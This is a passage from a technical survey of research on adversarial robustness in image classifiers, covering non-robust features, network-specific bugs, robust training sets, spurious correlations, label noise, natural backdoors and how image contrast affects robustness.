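A control experiment showed that not every attack followed by relabelling produces the same result. When the researchers attacked an adversarially trained network instead of an ordinary one, B scored only 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with fixed ones. With fixed targets, B gave the shifted label ("cat" for a bird) on 65.5% of test images, so it had mostly learned the visible content.

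### Other readings of the result

A small attack can also slightly strengthen robust features. With random targets, the visible content starts out unrelated to the label, so a faint trace of the target class, such as its typical shape, could give B something to learn. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this by training a linear model on ten provably robust features. The model reached 23.5% accuracy on the ordinary test set when trained with random targets, so robust features explain part of the random-target result. With fixed targets it reached only 6.81%, below chance. The fixed-target figure of 43.7% is therefore better evidence for non-robust features, although it is lower than the random-target figure.

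In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned whether the attack was needed by training a network on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong. The network still generalised to the correctly labelled test set. Wallace saw the relabelling experiment as one case of a network learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the finding but thought it supported their account. If a model mistakes a horse on grass for a frog because frogs often appear on green backgrounds, a second model can learn from that error that green backgrounds are associated with frogs, which is partly true. The second model could not learn anything useful from such errors if the first had relied on meaningless patterns.

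*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) gives a geometric explanation that doesn't depend on a predictive pattern. It treats natural images as points on a thin surface and supposes that the network's boundary runs very close to that surface, dipping just below pictures of cats and rising just above pictures of guacamole. An attack pushes a cat picture down through the boundary and a guacamole picture up through it. A new network trained on the moved pictures, with their attack labels, has to place its boundary above the moved cat pictures and below the moved guacamole pictures. The original cat pictures are higher than the moved ones, so they can easily end up on the correct side of the new boundary.

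If the dimpled account is right, Engstrom and colleagues' argument has a gap. They assumed that a meaningless pattern would be the same for every image, but the boundary would bend differently around different images. Model B could then reconstruct much of model A's boundary from A's errors and so classify accurately, even though the direction of the attack corresponds to nothing in nature. The relabelling experiment alone does not decide between the two accounts. Another possible explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons and small input changes exploit the overlaps.

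Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind *Feature Averaging*, raised another objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They argued that a truly "useful" pattern should help under more than one kind of training. They used a dataset similar to the relabelled sets, in which each unrelated photograph is slightly changed so that it produces the features an ordinary network computes for the image whose label it carries. They then trained networks on it with ordinary labelled training and with three self-supervised methods. Contrastive learning matches different crops of the same picture, masked image modelling fills in hidden patches, and diffusion removes added noise. They used a linear probe to measure what each network had learned.

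Li and colleagues' score is the probe's accuracy divided by its accuracy after the same kind of training on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.307 for the non-robust set and 0.791 for a set of robust features. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training, much like a meaningless sticker an attacker has planted in the training images.

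That conclusion seems too strong. A self-supervised network learns mainly what the picture shows, which in this dataset is unrelated to the label. Its training does little to make it represent a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting labels, and the pattern is just as predictive when the network fails to represent it.

The experiments do show that the training objective affects which faint patterns a network uses. When Li and colleagues extracted non-robust patterns from a contrastive network, new contrastive networks trained on those patterns reached 60.02% accuracy, but networks trained with labels reached only 18.71%. Similarly, attacks transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between label-trained and contrastive networks that shared an architecture. A pattern in the data may therefore be available to every network but make only some of them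 fragile.

### Attacks that carry no learnable signal

The relabelling result concerns the adversarial examples that standard PGD finds. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that others exist. The idea was to fool one network while leaving similar networks unaffected. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 called f and ten more copies f₁, …, f₁₀ from different random starting weights, then looked for a change δ that minimises

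L(f, x + δ, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x + δ, y).

The first term pushes f towards predicting the wrong class t. The second keeps the other ten networks predicting the true class y, which discourages changes that would push all the networks towards t.

At a budget of 8/255, this attack fooled f on 98.6% of images, almost as often as ordinary PGD (99.6%). But its examples fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD examples.

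Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. A new network scored 23.7% on correctly labelled test images after training on ordinary PGD examples, but only 2.5% after training on the non-transferring ones. In the second case, it had instead learned to name the next class in the list, which it did for 75.9% of test images. The attack had succeeded against f without adding anything that a new network could use to recognise the target class. Crawford and colleagues also confirmed this, with accuracies of 11.3% for random targets and 7.8% for fixed ones.

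Some adversarial examples exploit non-robust features in the training data, while others exploit bugs in a particular network. Retraining from different random starting weights changes the bugs, but the non-robust features remain in the data.

Nakkiran also built a toy dataset in which all the fragility comes from bugs. Each image is either black (pixel values of −1) or white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each pixel. A tenth of the labels are wrong. A linear rule can separate black from white even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. An attacker could then flip its answer on almost every test image by changing each pixel by 0.01.

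In this example, a defect in the data causes fragility because fitting the wrong labels forces the network to change its prediction between inputs that differ only in pixel noise. The effect requires both the wrong labels and the pixel noise. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the fragility also depends on training until the network has memorised the wrong labels.

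Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features, or all fragility to the dataset. They had claimed that repairing bugs would not be enough, because non-robust features would remain. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples fitted a trend in the original paper. Ilyas and colleagues had trained five architectures on the fixed-target images, and those that learned most from the images were also fooled most often by the original attacks. Nakkiran's examples fit this trend because they hardly transfer and new networks learn almost nothing about the true classes from them.

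### How common adversarial bugs are

Crawford and colleagues developed a way to estimate which kind of adversarial example an attack has produced. They train four more networks with the same design, data and procedure as the attacked network but different random starting weights, then average the four networks' class probabilities. This average should change a lot if the attack changed a pattern in the data, because all the networks have learned that pattern, but hardly at all if the attack exploited a bug.

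Let F(x) be the averaged probabilities for the original image and F(x′) those for the attacked one. The measure is

D = JS(F(x), F(x′)) / ρ,

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The number ρ is the average of the same distance between unaltered images from the two classes involved. A value of 1 means that the attack moved the ensemble's prediction as far as replacing the picture with one from the other class would. If ρ is 0.8 and the attack shifts the ensemble by 0.02, then D is 0.025, and the example counts as a bug under a cut-off of 0.05.

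Crawford and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of PGD and counted only the attacks that succeeded. By the 0.05 cut-off, 51.4% of these were bugs at a budget of 1/255, 32.3% at 3/255, 10.4% at 5/255 and 0.1% at 8/255. At 8/255, the budget that most benchmarks use, standard attacks therefore almost always change patterns that other networks also rely on.

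The 0.1% describes what PGD tends to find at 8/255 and does not show that bugs are rare at that budget. Nakkiran's attack used the same budget and, for nearly every image, found examples that hardly transferred. PGD keeps raising the probability of the target class after the network first makes a mistake, and with a large budget it can do so by adding more of the features that all the networks associate with that class.

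The figures also depend on the cut-off. At 1/255, the share of bugs is 23.1% with a cut-off of 0.01 and 64.3% with a cut-off of 0.10. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds probably form a continuum. The measure may also undercount bugs. The four extra networks share the attacked network's architecture and training method, so a weakness from either would look like a pattern in the data. For example, the measure would miss the weakness that Vardi and colleagues describe, which training itself gives to many networks.

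Another test suggests that the measure reflects a real property. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts to attacked images. Ordinary PGD examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Examples made by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and in 85.7% of cases the network returned to the correct class. Bugs seem to occupy such small regions of the input space that almost any further change moves the image out of them.

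The team also found that sharpness-aware minimisation removes many bugs but leaves the non-robust features in place. This method trains a network so that its loss stays low when its weights change slightly. It lowered the share of bugs at 1/255 from 51.4% to 9.2% and raised accuracy under that attack from 66.5% to 79.1%, but accuracy at 8/255 was still below 1%. Altering the features that networks share took an average change of 0.013 per pixel value, the same as after ordinary training, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. This agrees with Engstrom and colleagues' claim that a network without bugs could still be fragile.

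Adversarial training appears to reduce both weaknesses. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the adversarially trained network classified 61.6% of attacked images correctly. Bugs accounted for 26.1% of the successful attacks, a larger share than for the ordinary network, but far fewer attacks succeeded. The attacks relied almost entirely on shared features only when the perturbation size reached about 32/255.

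### A training set of robust features

If non-robust features cause fragility, removing them from the training images should make an ordinarily trained network robust. Nobody can list these features, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network R as a filter. Let g(x) be the features that R computes in its last layer before the classification. For each training image x with label y, they took a random, unrelated training image and altered it by gradient descent until its features were close to g(x), that is, they minimised

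‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖

over the pixel values of the new image x_r. They stored x_r with the label y. The change could be as large as necessary, and the results look recognisably like the class they stand for. Because the starting image is random, any pattern in it that R ignores should have no connection to the label.

A network trained on these images in the ordinary way correctly classified 85.4% of unaltered test images, and 48.2% under attacks of Euclidean size 0.25. A network trained on the original images correctly classified 4.49% under the same attack. As a control, the researchers built another set the same way but used an ordinary network's features. A network trained on that set correctly classified 87.68% of unaltered images and 0.82% under attack.

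Engstrom and colleagues took this as proof that no standard part of training, such as the optimiser or the architecture, makes networks fragile on every dataset. The network that learned from the robust set was trained with all of those parts. But the robust set's pixels come from an adversarially trained network, not from a better sample of photographs, so part of the change in the data came from adversarial training. The experiment shows that training images can pass on robustness, but not that anyone could collect such images with a camera.

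The robustness that they pass on is also limited. Under attacks of size 0.5, accuracy fell to 21.85%, compared with 70.9% for adversarial training. The replication by Crawford and colleagues used the ℓ∞ norm and 100-step PGD, and the gap was even larger at 8/255:

| Training | Unaltered test images | Attacked at 3/255 | Attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
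| Ordinary, on the control set | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary, on the robust set | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

Researchers disagree about why training on the robust set produces much less robustness than adversarial training does, and the answer affects how much of the fragility we should attribute to the data.

### Why the robust set falls short

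Overfitting explains part of the gap, and the difference between rewritten images and photographs explains another part. When Ilyas and colleagues attacked their robust-set network with perturbations of size 0.25, its accuracy was 77.33% on the rewritten images it had trained on, 62.49% on new images rewritten in the same way, and 48.27% on ordinary test images.

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, argued that much of the apparent robustness was not real. They trained several networks on the public version of the robust set and attacked them at 8/255. A small convolutional network kept 60.02% accuracy against a form of PGD with the usual loss, but only 0.07% against the gradient-free Square Attack. An attack without gradients has less information, so when it does far better than a gradient attack, the gradients are probably misleading.

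The cause was overconfidence. The networks gave nearly every test image a probability close to 1 for the predicted class, which left PGD without a useful gradient. Researchers call this problem obfuscated gradients and had previously found it mainly in defences that add random or non-differentiable steps to a model. Tsilivis and colleagues found that changing the training data alone could produce it.

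Hidden gradients can make a fragile network look robust, but they cannot explain the robust-set network's 2.0% score at 8/255 in the table above, because the gradient attack used there succeeded. Hidden gradients may have inflated the 42.2% score at 3/255, since Crawford and colleagues did not use AutoAttack there.

The results also seem to depend on data augmentation, the random flips and crops that normally vary the images during training. Tsilivis and colleagues did not use it. Li and colleagues tested its effect using AutoAttack with a Euclidean budget of 0.5. A network trained on the robust set scored 8.24% without augmentation and 19.49% with flips and crops, which is close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had measured with PGD. So with normal augmentation, the modest robustness in the original experiment was probably mostly real, though still far below that of adversarial training.

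Li and colleagues argued that the gap exists because robust features are not enough. They used all four of their methods to train networks on robust sets, then tested the networks with AutoAttack at 4/255. When the set came from a robust network trained with labels, accuracy under the worst method was 0.23%. They concluded that fragility has sources in both the model and the data, and that a defence has to address both, for example through adversarial training.

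This conclusion requires the robust set to contain only robust features, which Crawford and colleagues give reasons to doubt. They had expected networks trained on the robust set to lack protection against bugs, which would have supported Li and colleagues. But at a budget of 8/255, only 6.4% of the successful attacks on such a network were bugs. Almost all the others changed features that similarly trained networks shared, at budgets close to those that work on ordinary networks, so non-robust features had apparently re-emerged during training.

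Crawford and colleagues tested whether the network trained on the robust set had learned robust features. They used it as the filter for another rewritten dataset. If it had learned robust features, the new images should have looked like the classes in their labels, as those in the original robust set do. Instead, they looked like the random images the procedure started from, much like those in the control set built with an ordinary network.

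Their explanation is that a robust feature can contain many non-robust ones. An adversarially trained network may recognise a cat's ear by combining many faint cues so that no small change can reverse the total. A picture rewritten to match that feature will contain the cues but not the network's way of combining them. A new network trained on such pictures in the ordinary way can rely on a few of the cues and ignore the rest, and an attacker can then reverse those few. On this view, a feature's robustness depends partly on how the network computes the feature, so no set of images can fully determine it.

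This seems the best explanation of the failure at 8/255, although the rewritten images were compared only by eye. If the robust set never isolated robust features, we cannot tell from its failure whether such features would be enough. This explanation also weakens the idea that fragility is a property of the data alone, because the same images allow both robust and fragile solutions, and ordinary training found a fragile one.

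### Optimising a dataset for robustness

The robust set gets its robustness from an already trained network. Tsilivis and colleagues instead tried to find a robust dataset directly, by optimising the pixels of the training images. This is difficult because seeing the effect of each change to the training set would normally require training a new network.

They avoided this by using kernel regression, which has no training loop. It predicts the label of an image x from the training images X and their labels Y with the formula

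f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ Y,

where K measures how similar two images are. The prediction is a weighted combination of the training labels, with weights that depend on these similarities. For one particular choice of K, the neural tangent kernel, the formula gives the output of an infinitely wide neural network after training. Because the training images appear explicitly in the formula, one can compute how a small change to any of their pixels would affect the prediction for another image.

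The method, called adv-KIP, starts with a sample of real training images. It then repeatedly draws a fresh batch from the training data, attacks that batch with PGD, and adjusts the sample's pixels and labels to lower the loss on the attacked batch. This resembles adversarial training, except that the outer step changes the data instead of the weights.

On MNIST, with 40,000 images, a three-layer kernel and a budget of 0.3, optimising the training images raised accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack from 0.07% to 42.94%. Accuracy on unaltered digits fell only from 98.46% to 97.67%, and the optimised digits still looked like digits. A convolutional kernel reached 76.62% under PGD with only 5,000 images. On CIFAR-10, the best accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 36.30%, with 60.14% on unaltered images.

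Real neural networks trained on the optimised sets did even better under PGD attacks. On MNIST, a small convolutional network kept 97.17% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, compared with 95.82% for the same design after adversarial training. But its accuracy fell to 0.00% under AutoAttack, while the adversarially trained network kept 88.77%. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding network's accuracy fell from 67.03% under PGD to 0.00% under AutoAttack, and none of the four architectures stayed above 1% under AutoAttack.

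These networks were as overconfident as the ones trained on the robust set. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD began to rise only after about 250 passes through the data, when the training loss had reached zero and further training mainly made the network more confident. The optimisation had scored each dataset by how well the resulting network resisted a gradient attack, and it is easier to defeat such an attack by shrinking the gradients than by making the model robust. Adversarial training also uses gradient attacks, but the robustness it produces holds up under AutoAttack. Tsilivis and colleagues could not explain why optimising the weights produces this robustness when optimising the data does not.

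## Experiments that add or remove bias in the training data

Researchers have tested dataset bias in the ordinary sense by planting spurious features in training images, corrupting their labels and changing their contrast, then measuring the effect on robustness. Wrong labels make a network more fragile if it memorises them. A spurious feature can raise robust accuracy, provided that it is too large for the attacker to erase and still correlates with the label at test time. The largest measured effect came from raising the contrast of CIFAR-10 images, which is hardly a bias. It increased the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks from 43.2% to 79.4%.

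### Spurious features

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argued that spurious correlations explain at most part of the fragility that several earlier papers had blamed on them. They began with linear regression, in which a model predicts a number Y as a weighted sum θ·X of its input features. The core features determine Y, apart from some noise. The spurious features correlate with the core features but carry no further information about Y.

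An attacker who can add any δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε will push the prediction further in whichever direction it already errs. The worst squared error on one input is therefore

(|Y − θ·X| + ε‖θ‖_q)², where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The factor ‖θ‖_q is the attacker's leverage, the distance that the prediction moves per unit of budget. Under an ℓ2 budget it is the ordinary length of θ, and under an ℓ∞ budget it is the sum of the absolute weights. Averaging over normally distributed data gives the adversarial loss

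L(θ) = c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖_q)²,

where σ is the model's root-mean-square error without an attack, c₁ = √(2/π), or about 0.80, and c₂ = 1 − c₁², or about 0.36. With ε = 0 the loss is simply σ². As ε grows, it becomes worthwhile to accept a larger ordinary error in exchange for less leverage.

Putting weight on a spurious feature can reduce leverage. Suppose the input has one core feature and one spurious feature, which always have the same value before an attack. The weights (1, 0) use only the core feature, while (0.5, 0.5) use both equally, and both models give the same output on every unattacked input. Under an ℓ2 budget, the leverage is 1 for the first model but only √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71, for the second. Adversarial training would therefore produce the model that uses the spurious feature. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the leverage is 1 for both models, because the attacker can change both features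 by ε at once.

The ℓ∞ result changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale. If it is always three times the core feature, the weights (0, 1/3) give the same clean predictions, and the leverage drops to 0.33. In simulations by Moayeri and colleagues with two core and three spurious features, a larger ε shifted weight to the spurious features under ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets, but under ℓ∞ it did so only when those features had a larger scale.

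They then looked for the same effect in 20 adversarially trained ImageNet models, which were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s trained against ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks at five budgets each. Of the five benchmarks, ImageNet-9 is the easiest to interpret. Its images show objects pasted onto new backgrounds, taken from either another picture of the same class or a random picture. The difference in accuracy between the two kinds of background shows how much a model depends on a background that matches the object. Nine of the ten ℓ2 models and five of the ten ℓ∞ models had a larger difference than ordinary networks. The ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ2 budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy on random backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

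Results on the other benchmarks mostly agreed:

- **Waterbirds** shows land birds and water birds, and 95% of its training images have the matching background. After linear probing, mismatched backgrounds hurt all ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models more than they hurt ordinary networks.
- **ObjectNet** consists of household objects that people photographed at home, in unusual positions and settings. Adversarially trained models lost a larger share of their ImageNet accuracy on it than ordinary models did. They lost no larger share on images with added noise or blur, which leave the usual backgrounds in place.
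- **RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M** allow researchers to add noise to the object or to its surroundings. ℓ2 training made models relatively more sensitive to the surroundings on both, but ℓ∞ training did so only on RIVAL10.

So adversarial training made these networks less fragile but, in most cases, more dependent on backgrounds. If background shortcuts were the main source of fragility, we would expect dependence on backgrounds to fall as fragility fell.

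These comparisons changed the training method rather than the data. To change the data, Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images and trained ResNet-18 networks on them from scratch with ordinary training. In the most biased version, 95% of the aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer were tinted red, and 95% of the images in the other five classes were tinted green. In the unbiased version, the tint was unrelated to the class. Each network's test images had the same correlation between tint and class as its training images.

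The stronger the correlation, the higher the accuracy under attack. Some improvement was expected because the tint is an extra clue, and it also raised accuracy on unattacked images, but the gain under attack was up to four times as large. Making images lighter or darker instead of tinting them had the same effect. Real backgrounds also had this effect when the researchers fine-tuned models on ImageNet-9 pictures with fitting or random backgrounds and attacked them on pictures of the same kind.

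The tint probably helps because an attacker cannot remove it. It raises every value in one colour channel by 0.25, or about 64/255, which is eight times the common attack limit of 8/255. Even under attack, the network can still use the tint to narrow the likely classes to five. A tint of 4/255 should have the opposite effect, because an attacker could change a red tint to green and so direct the network to the wrong five classes.

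The benefit also requires the correlation to hold at test time. A dog with a red tint would mislead the biased network without any attack. The experiment shows that a badly biased model can be less fragile on data that share the bias, not that spurious features are desirable. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that their visible tints and backgrounds may differ from the imperceptible patterns that earlier researchers blamed for fragility.

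### Wrong labels

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, worked out when memorised wrong labels are enough to make a model fragile almost everywhere. Suppose the inputs fall into N equally common clusters of radius ρ, each with a single true class, and each training label is wrong with probability η. If the training set has at least

m = (N/η) · ln(N/t)

examples, then with probability at least 1 − t every cluster contains a mislabelled one. Two points in the same cluster are at most 2ρ apart. If a classifier fits every training label, an attacker can therefore cause an error on any input by moving it a distance of at most 2ρ, to the mislabelled example in its cluster.

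With 100 clusters and 1% wrong labels, about 76,000 training examples give a 95% chance that every cluster contains at least one mislabeled example. The classifier then has zero robust accuracy, even though it may be right on nearly every unattacked input. This holds for any kind of model that fits the training labels perfectly.

Photographs do not meet the condition at the usual attack sizes. For an attack of 8/255, each cluster would need a radius of 4/255, so its pictures would be nearly identical, and most photographs have no such near-copies in the training set. Sanyal and colleagues accept that real networks are much more fragile than memorised labels alone can explain.

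The first experiment used artificial clusters, made by adding random noise to one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1. This gave 4,000 training images, some with flipped labels. When the noise was weak, the network could not tell mislabelled copies from correctly labelled ones, so it failed to memorise the wrong labels and remained robust. When the noise was strong enough for the network to fit every label, errors under attack rose with the share of wrong labels. For some shares, the network still made almost no errors on unattacked test images.

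The network's internal features also suggested that the wrong labels were the cause. Most successful adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images of the opposite digit. Far fewer adversarial examples succeeded at training step 20, when the network had learned the correct labels but not yet the wrong ones, than at step 160, when it had fitted both. This matches Nakkiran's finding, on similarly artificial images, that stopping training early prevents the fragility.

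The pattern persisted on the full MNIST dataset. As the researchers gave random labels to a growing share of the training images, error under PGD attacks rose sharply, while error on unaltered test images rose much more slowly. Test accuracy can therefore greatly understate the damage from label errors.

Adversarial training partly prevents networks from fitting wrong labels. When 15% of MNIST's training labels were random, an ordinary network fitted the whole training set, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, all but three of which had random labels. But MNIST has 60,000 training images, so about 9,000 would have had random labels, and the adversarially trained network must have fitted most of them.

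The harm from wrong labels also depends on how the model represents its inputs. In one construction by Sanyal and colleagues, the inputs are points on a line, and the true label depends on certain binary digits of the nearest whole number. Two kinds of model learn from the same data, some of it mislabeled. A model that works with those digits cannot fit the wrong labels, and the version with the fewest training errors is fully robust. A model that divides the line into intervals can fit all the wrong labels and still classify every new point correctly, but an attacker can then cause errors on at least 10% of points with an arbitrarily small change.

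MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain some real label errors, which ordinary networks memorise. Sanyal and colleagues concluded that removing them would not be enough to make networks robust, partly because correct labels can also be too coarse. They trained one ResNet-50 on the broad categories of CIFAR-100 and another on its 100 detailed classes, then added up the second network's scores within each broad category. The network trained on detailed labels made fewer errors under attack at every perturbation size tested. This agrees with the *Feature Averaging* experiments on CIFAR-10 and suggests that even correct labels can make a network more fragile.

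### Rare kinds of image

Skewed sampling creates a related problem. If a training set has only one picture of an unusual breed of cat, that picture is hard to distinguish from a mislabelled example during training. Sanyal and colleagues found that models memorise such pictures under ordinary training, which helps on similar test images, but tend to ignore them under adversarial training.

They illustrated the difference with points in a plane. The points filled circles of various sizes, each with its own label, and smaller circles held fewer points. An ordinary network classified every circle correctly, but its boundary ran very close to many of them. An adversarially trained network left more room around the large circles but misclassified some of the small ones. Rare kinds of examples therefore did badly under both methods, since they were easy to attack after ordinary training and sometimes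 misclassified even without an attack after adversarial training.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 fitted 99.98% of its training images after ordinary training, but 86.03% after adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 1. Its test accuracy fell from 95.25% to 81.62%. The misclassified training images were unusual by one measure, self-influence, which is how much the chance of classifying an image correctly depends on having trained on that image. They had higher self-influence than other images of their classes, so the rest of the dataset gave the network less help with them.

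Xiong and colleagues report a similar pattern across the research they surveyed. Robust accuracy tends to be higher when a class's examples lie close together, and adversarial examples are common in regions with few training examples. This evidence is mostly correlational, and rare images may also be harder to recognise. Even in the circle experiment, the rare groups were also the smallest. None of these comparisons varies the size of a whole class while keeping its content the same, so we cannot tell from them how much robust accuracy a class loses because it is rare.

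### Patterns that ordinary datasets already contain

Planted tints and flipped labels are artificial, but ordinary datasets may also contain exploitable correlations, and research on backdoors provides some evidence of them. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data so that a trigger, such as a small sticker, later makes the model choose a particular class. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched for triggers that work without tampering. They examined 56 ordinary models from the internet and found 315 of these natural backdoors, with at least one in every model.

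Adding a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels, which covers 0.9% of an ImageNet picture, caused a VGG16 network to assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to the same wrong class. In a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the prediction for 90% of the test reviews.

To test whether these weaknesses come from the data, Tao and colleagues built triggers on three CIFAR-10 networks with different architectures and tried them on five others. Most of the triggers succeeded on more than 70% of images. The least successful kind, which changed an image's overall style, still worked on about half the images for three of the networks, compared with 10% for random guessing. They concluded that the dataset was the main cause and that the architecture and training procedure mattered less. They suspected that all the networks had learned the same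 low-level spurious features.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the experiment never changed the data. All eight networks came from one code repository and may have shared training settings. Vardi and colleagues also proved that standard training can give different networks a common weakness even when the labels are random. Even if the patterns come from the data, a network does not have to depend on them. Tao and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network on images with triggers, which cut the success rate of patch triggers from 94.99% to 26.93% while lowering ordinary accuracy only from 93.07% to 91.04%.

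A more direct approach is to find patterns in the data first and then test whether models respond to them. In *Statistical Adversaries*, Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) searched ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to particular labels and used statistical controls to discard chance correlations. The remaining patterns changed models' predictions in the expected direction across different architectures. This is stronger evidence for a cause in the data, because the researchers could predict the errors from the dataset without searching a trained network for weaknesses. The decisive test would be to remove such a pattern from the training images, retrain, and see whether the weakness disappears.

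*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives another example from ImageNet, in which a small change to a picture makes a model classify it as a tennis ball. The paper argues that it is impossible to tell a planted trigger from a natural feature without strong assumptions about the data.

Natural backdoors overlap only partly with adversarial fragility. Many of the triggers are visible, and a patch trigger can change a few pixels by any amount. Tao and colleagues also cite evidence that making a model robust to small changes does little to remove backdoors. These studies support the claim that networks trained on the same data share exploitable tendencies, but they provide less evidence about errors caused by changes of at most 8/255 per pixel.

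### The look of the images and the choice of task

Robustness can also change a great deal when the sample is fair and every label is right. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, showed this first with a calculation. Spread the inputs evenly over a cube with d dimensions, and let the label depend on whether the first coordinate exceeds one half. A perfect classifier is then open to attack only if that coordinate is within ε of one half, which happens for a share 2ε of the inputs. Now rearrange the points so that the label depends on whether the sum of all the coordinates exceeds d/2. Perfect accuracy is still possible, but the share of inputs open to attack is now at least

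1 − 1/(4dε²).

For d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, the share rises from 6% to at least 92%. The rearrangement is reversible, so it keeps all the information about the labels. It only spreads that information over many coordinates, all of which the attacker can shift slightly.

Ding and colleagues then altered real images in ways that leave the content recognisable. For CIFAR-10 they used a contrast adjustment called saturation, which replaces each pixel value x with

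½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/s).

The setting s = 2 leaves the image unchanged, and higher settings push pixel values towards 0 or 1. At s = 16, 0.4 becomes 0.09 and 0.6 becomes 0.91. For MNIST, the researchers either rounded every pixel to black or white, or blurred the edges of the digits. They trained new networks on each version and tested them on the same version, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST.

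| Images | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, reduced contrast (s = 1) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original (s = 2) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, raised contrast (s = 4) | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, raised contrast (s = 16) | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| MNIST, black and white only | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
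| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, most blurred | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |

Ordinary accuracy hardly changed, but robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 33.0% to 79.4%. At s = 16, the attack caused almost no errors beyond those the network already made on clean images. Changing the network's width had a much smaller effect. On the original images, robust accuracy was 35.0% for the narrowest network, 45.5% for one four times as wide, and 43.2% for one sixteen times as wide.

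This may be partly because saturation enlarges the differences between mid-tones, while the limit on the attacker's changes stays the same. Saturation also leaves most pixels near 0 or 1, where a network can learn to round off small changes, as in Schmidt and colleagues' simple model, in which every coordinate is +1 or −1.

Ding and colleagues tested two geometric explanations, and neither was sufficient. The first was that a pixel near 0 or 1 leaves the attacker less room, because the altered image must stay within the legal range. Letting the attack exceed that range made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. The second was that saturation moves the classes further apart. To test this on MNIST, the researchers reduced the contrast of sharper digits until their classes were as close together as those of blurred digits. The networks still resisted attack on 98.6% of black-and-white digits and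 95.5% of original digits, but on only 90.3% of blurred ones.

These results concern adversarially trained networks and a 10-step or 40-step PGD attack, so they measure how much robustness adversarial training can achieve on each version of the data. They do not show that ordinary training on high-contrast images produces a robust network. Merely brightening or darkening CIFAR-10 changed robust accuracy considerably, so scores on two image benchmarks could differ because of the cameras' exposure settings.

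A task can become harder without making models more fragile. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothes, an ordinary network scored 92.7%, and an adversarially trained one scored 65.3% under attack. When Ding and colleagues reduced the pictures to their outlines, the first score fell to 88.3%, but the second rose to 86.6%.

The choice of task seems to matter even when the images stay the same. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, blended each MNIST digit with a random CIFAR-10 photograph in equal parts. They trained some networks to name the digit and others to name the object, using three architectures and 20 random starts for each. To compare tasks with different clean accuracies, they measured

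R = (average accuracy over all attack sizes from 0 to 0.3) / (accuracy without an attack).

A model with 90% clean accuracy and an average accuracy of 45% over the whole range would have R = 0.5. After the first pass through the data, R was higher for digits than for objects in all three architectures. Both tasks used the same kind of blended image, so the number of pixels and the overall look of the images can't explain the difference. R may be higher for digits because their bright strokes are harder to disguise than the finer details of a photograph.

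Kunhardt and colleagues also found that networks were usually less robust on the blended images than on the originals, which they took as evidence that the image distribution matters too. But blending halves the contrast of both pictures, so an attack of a given size is twice as large relative to the digit or the object. That alone could explain much of the drop in robustness. They also used only the one-step fast gradient sign method, which can fail on very confident networks and so may have made the digit networks look more robust than they are.

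## Experiments that change the pretrained backbone

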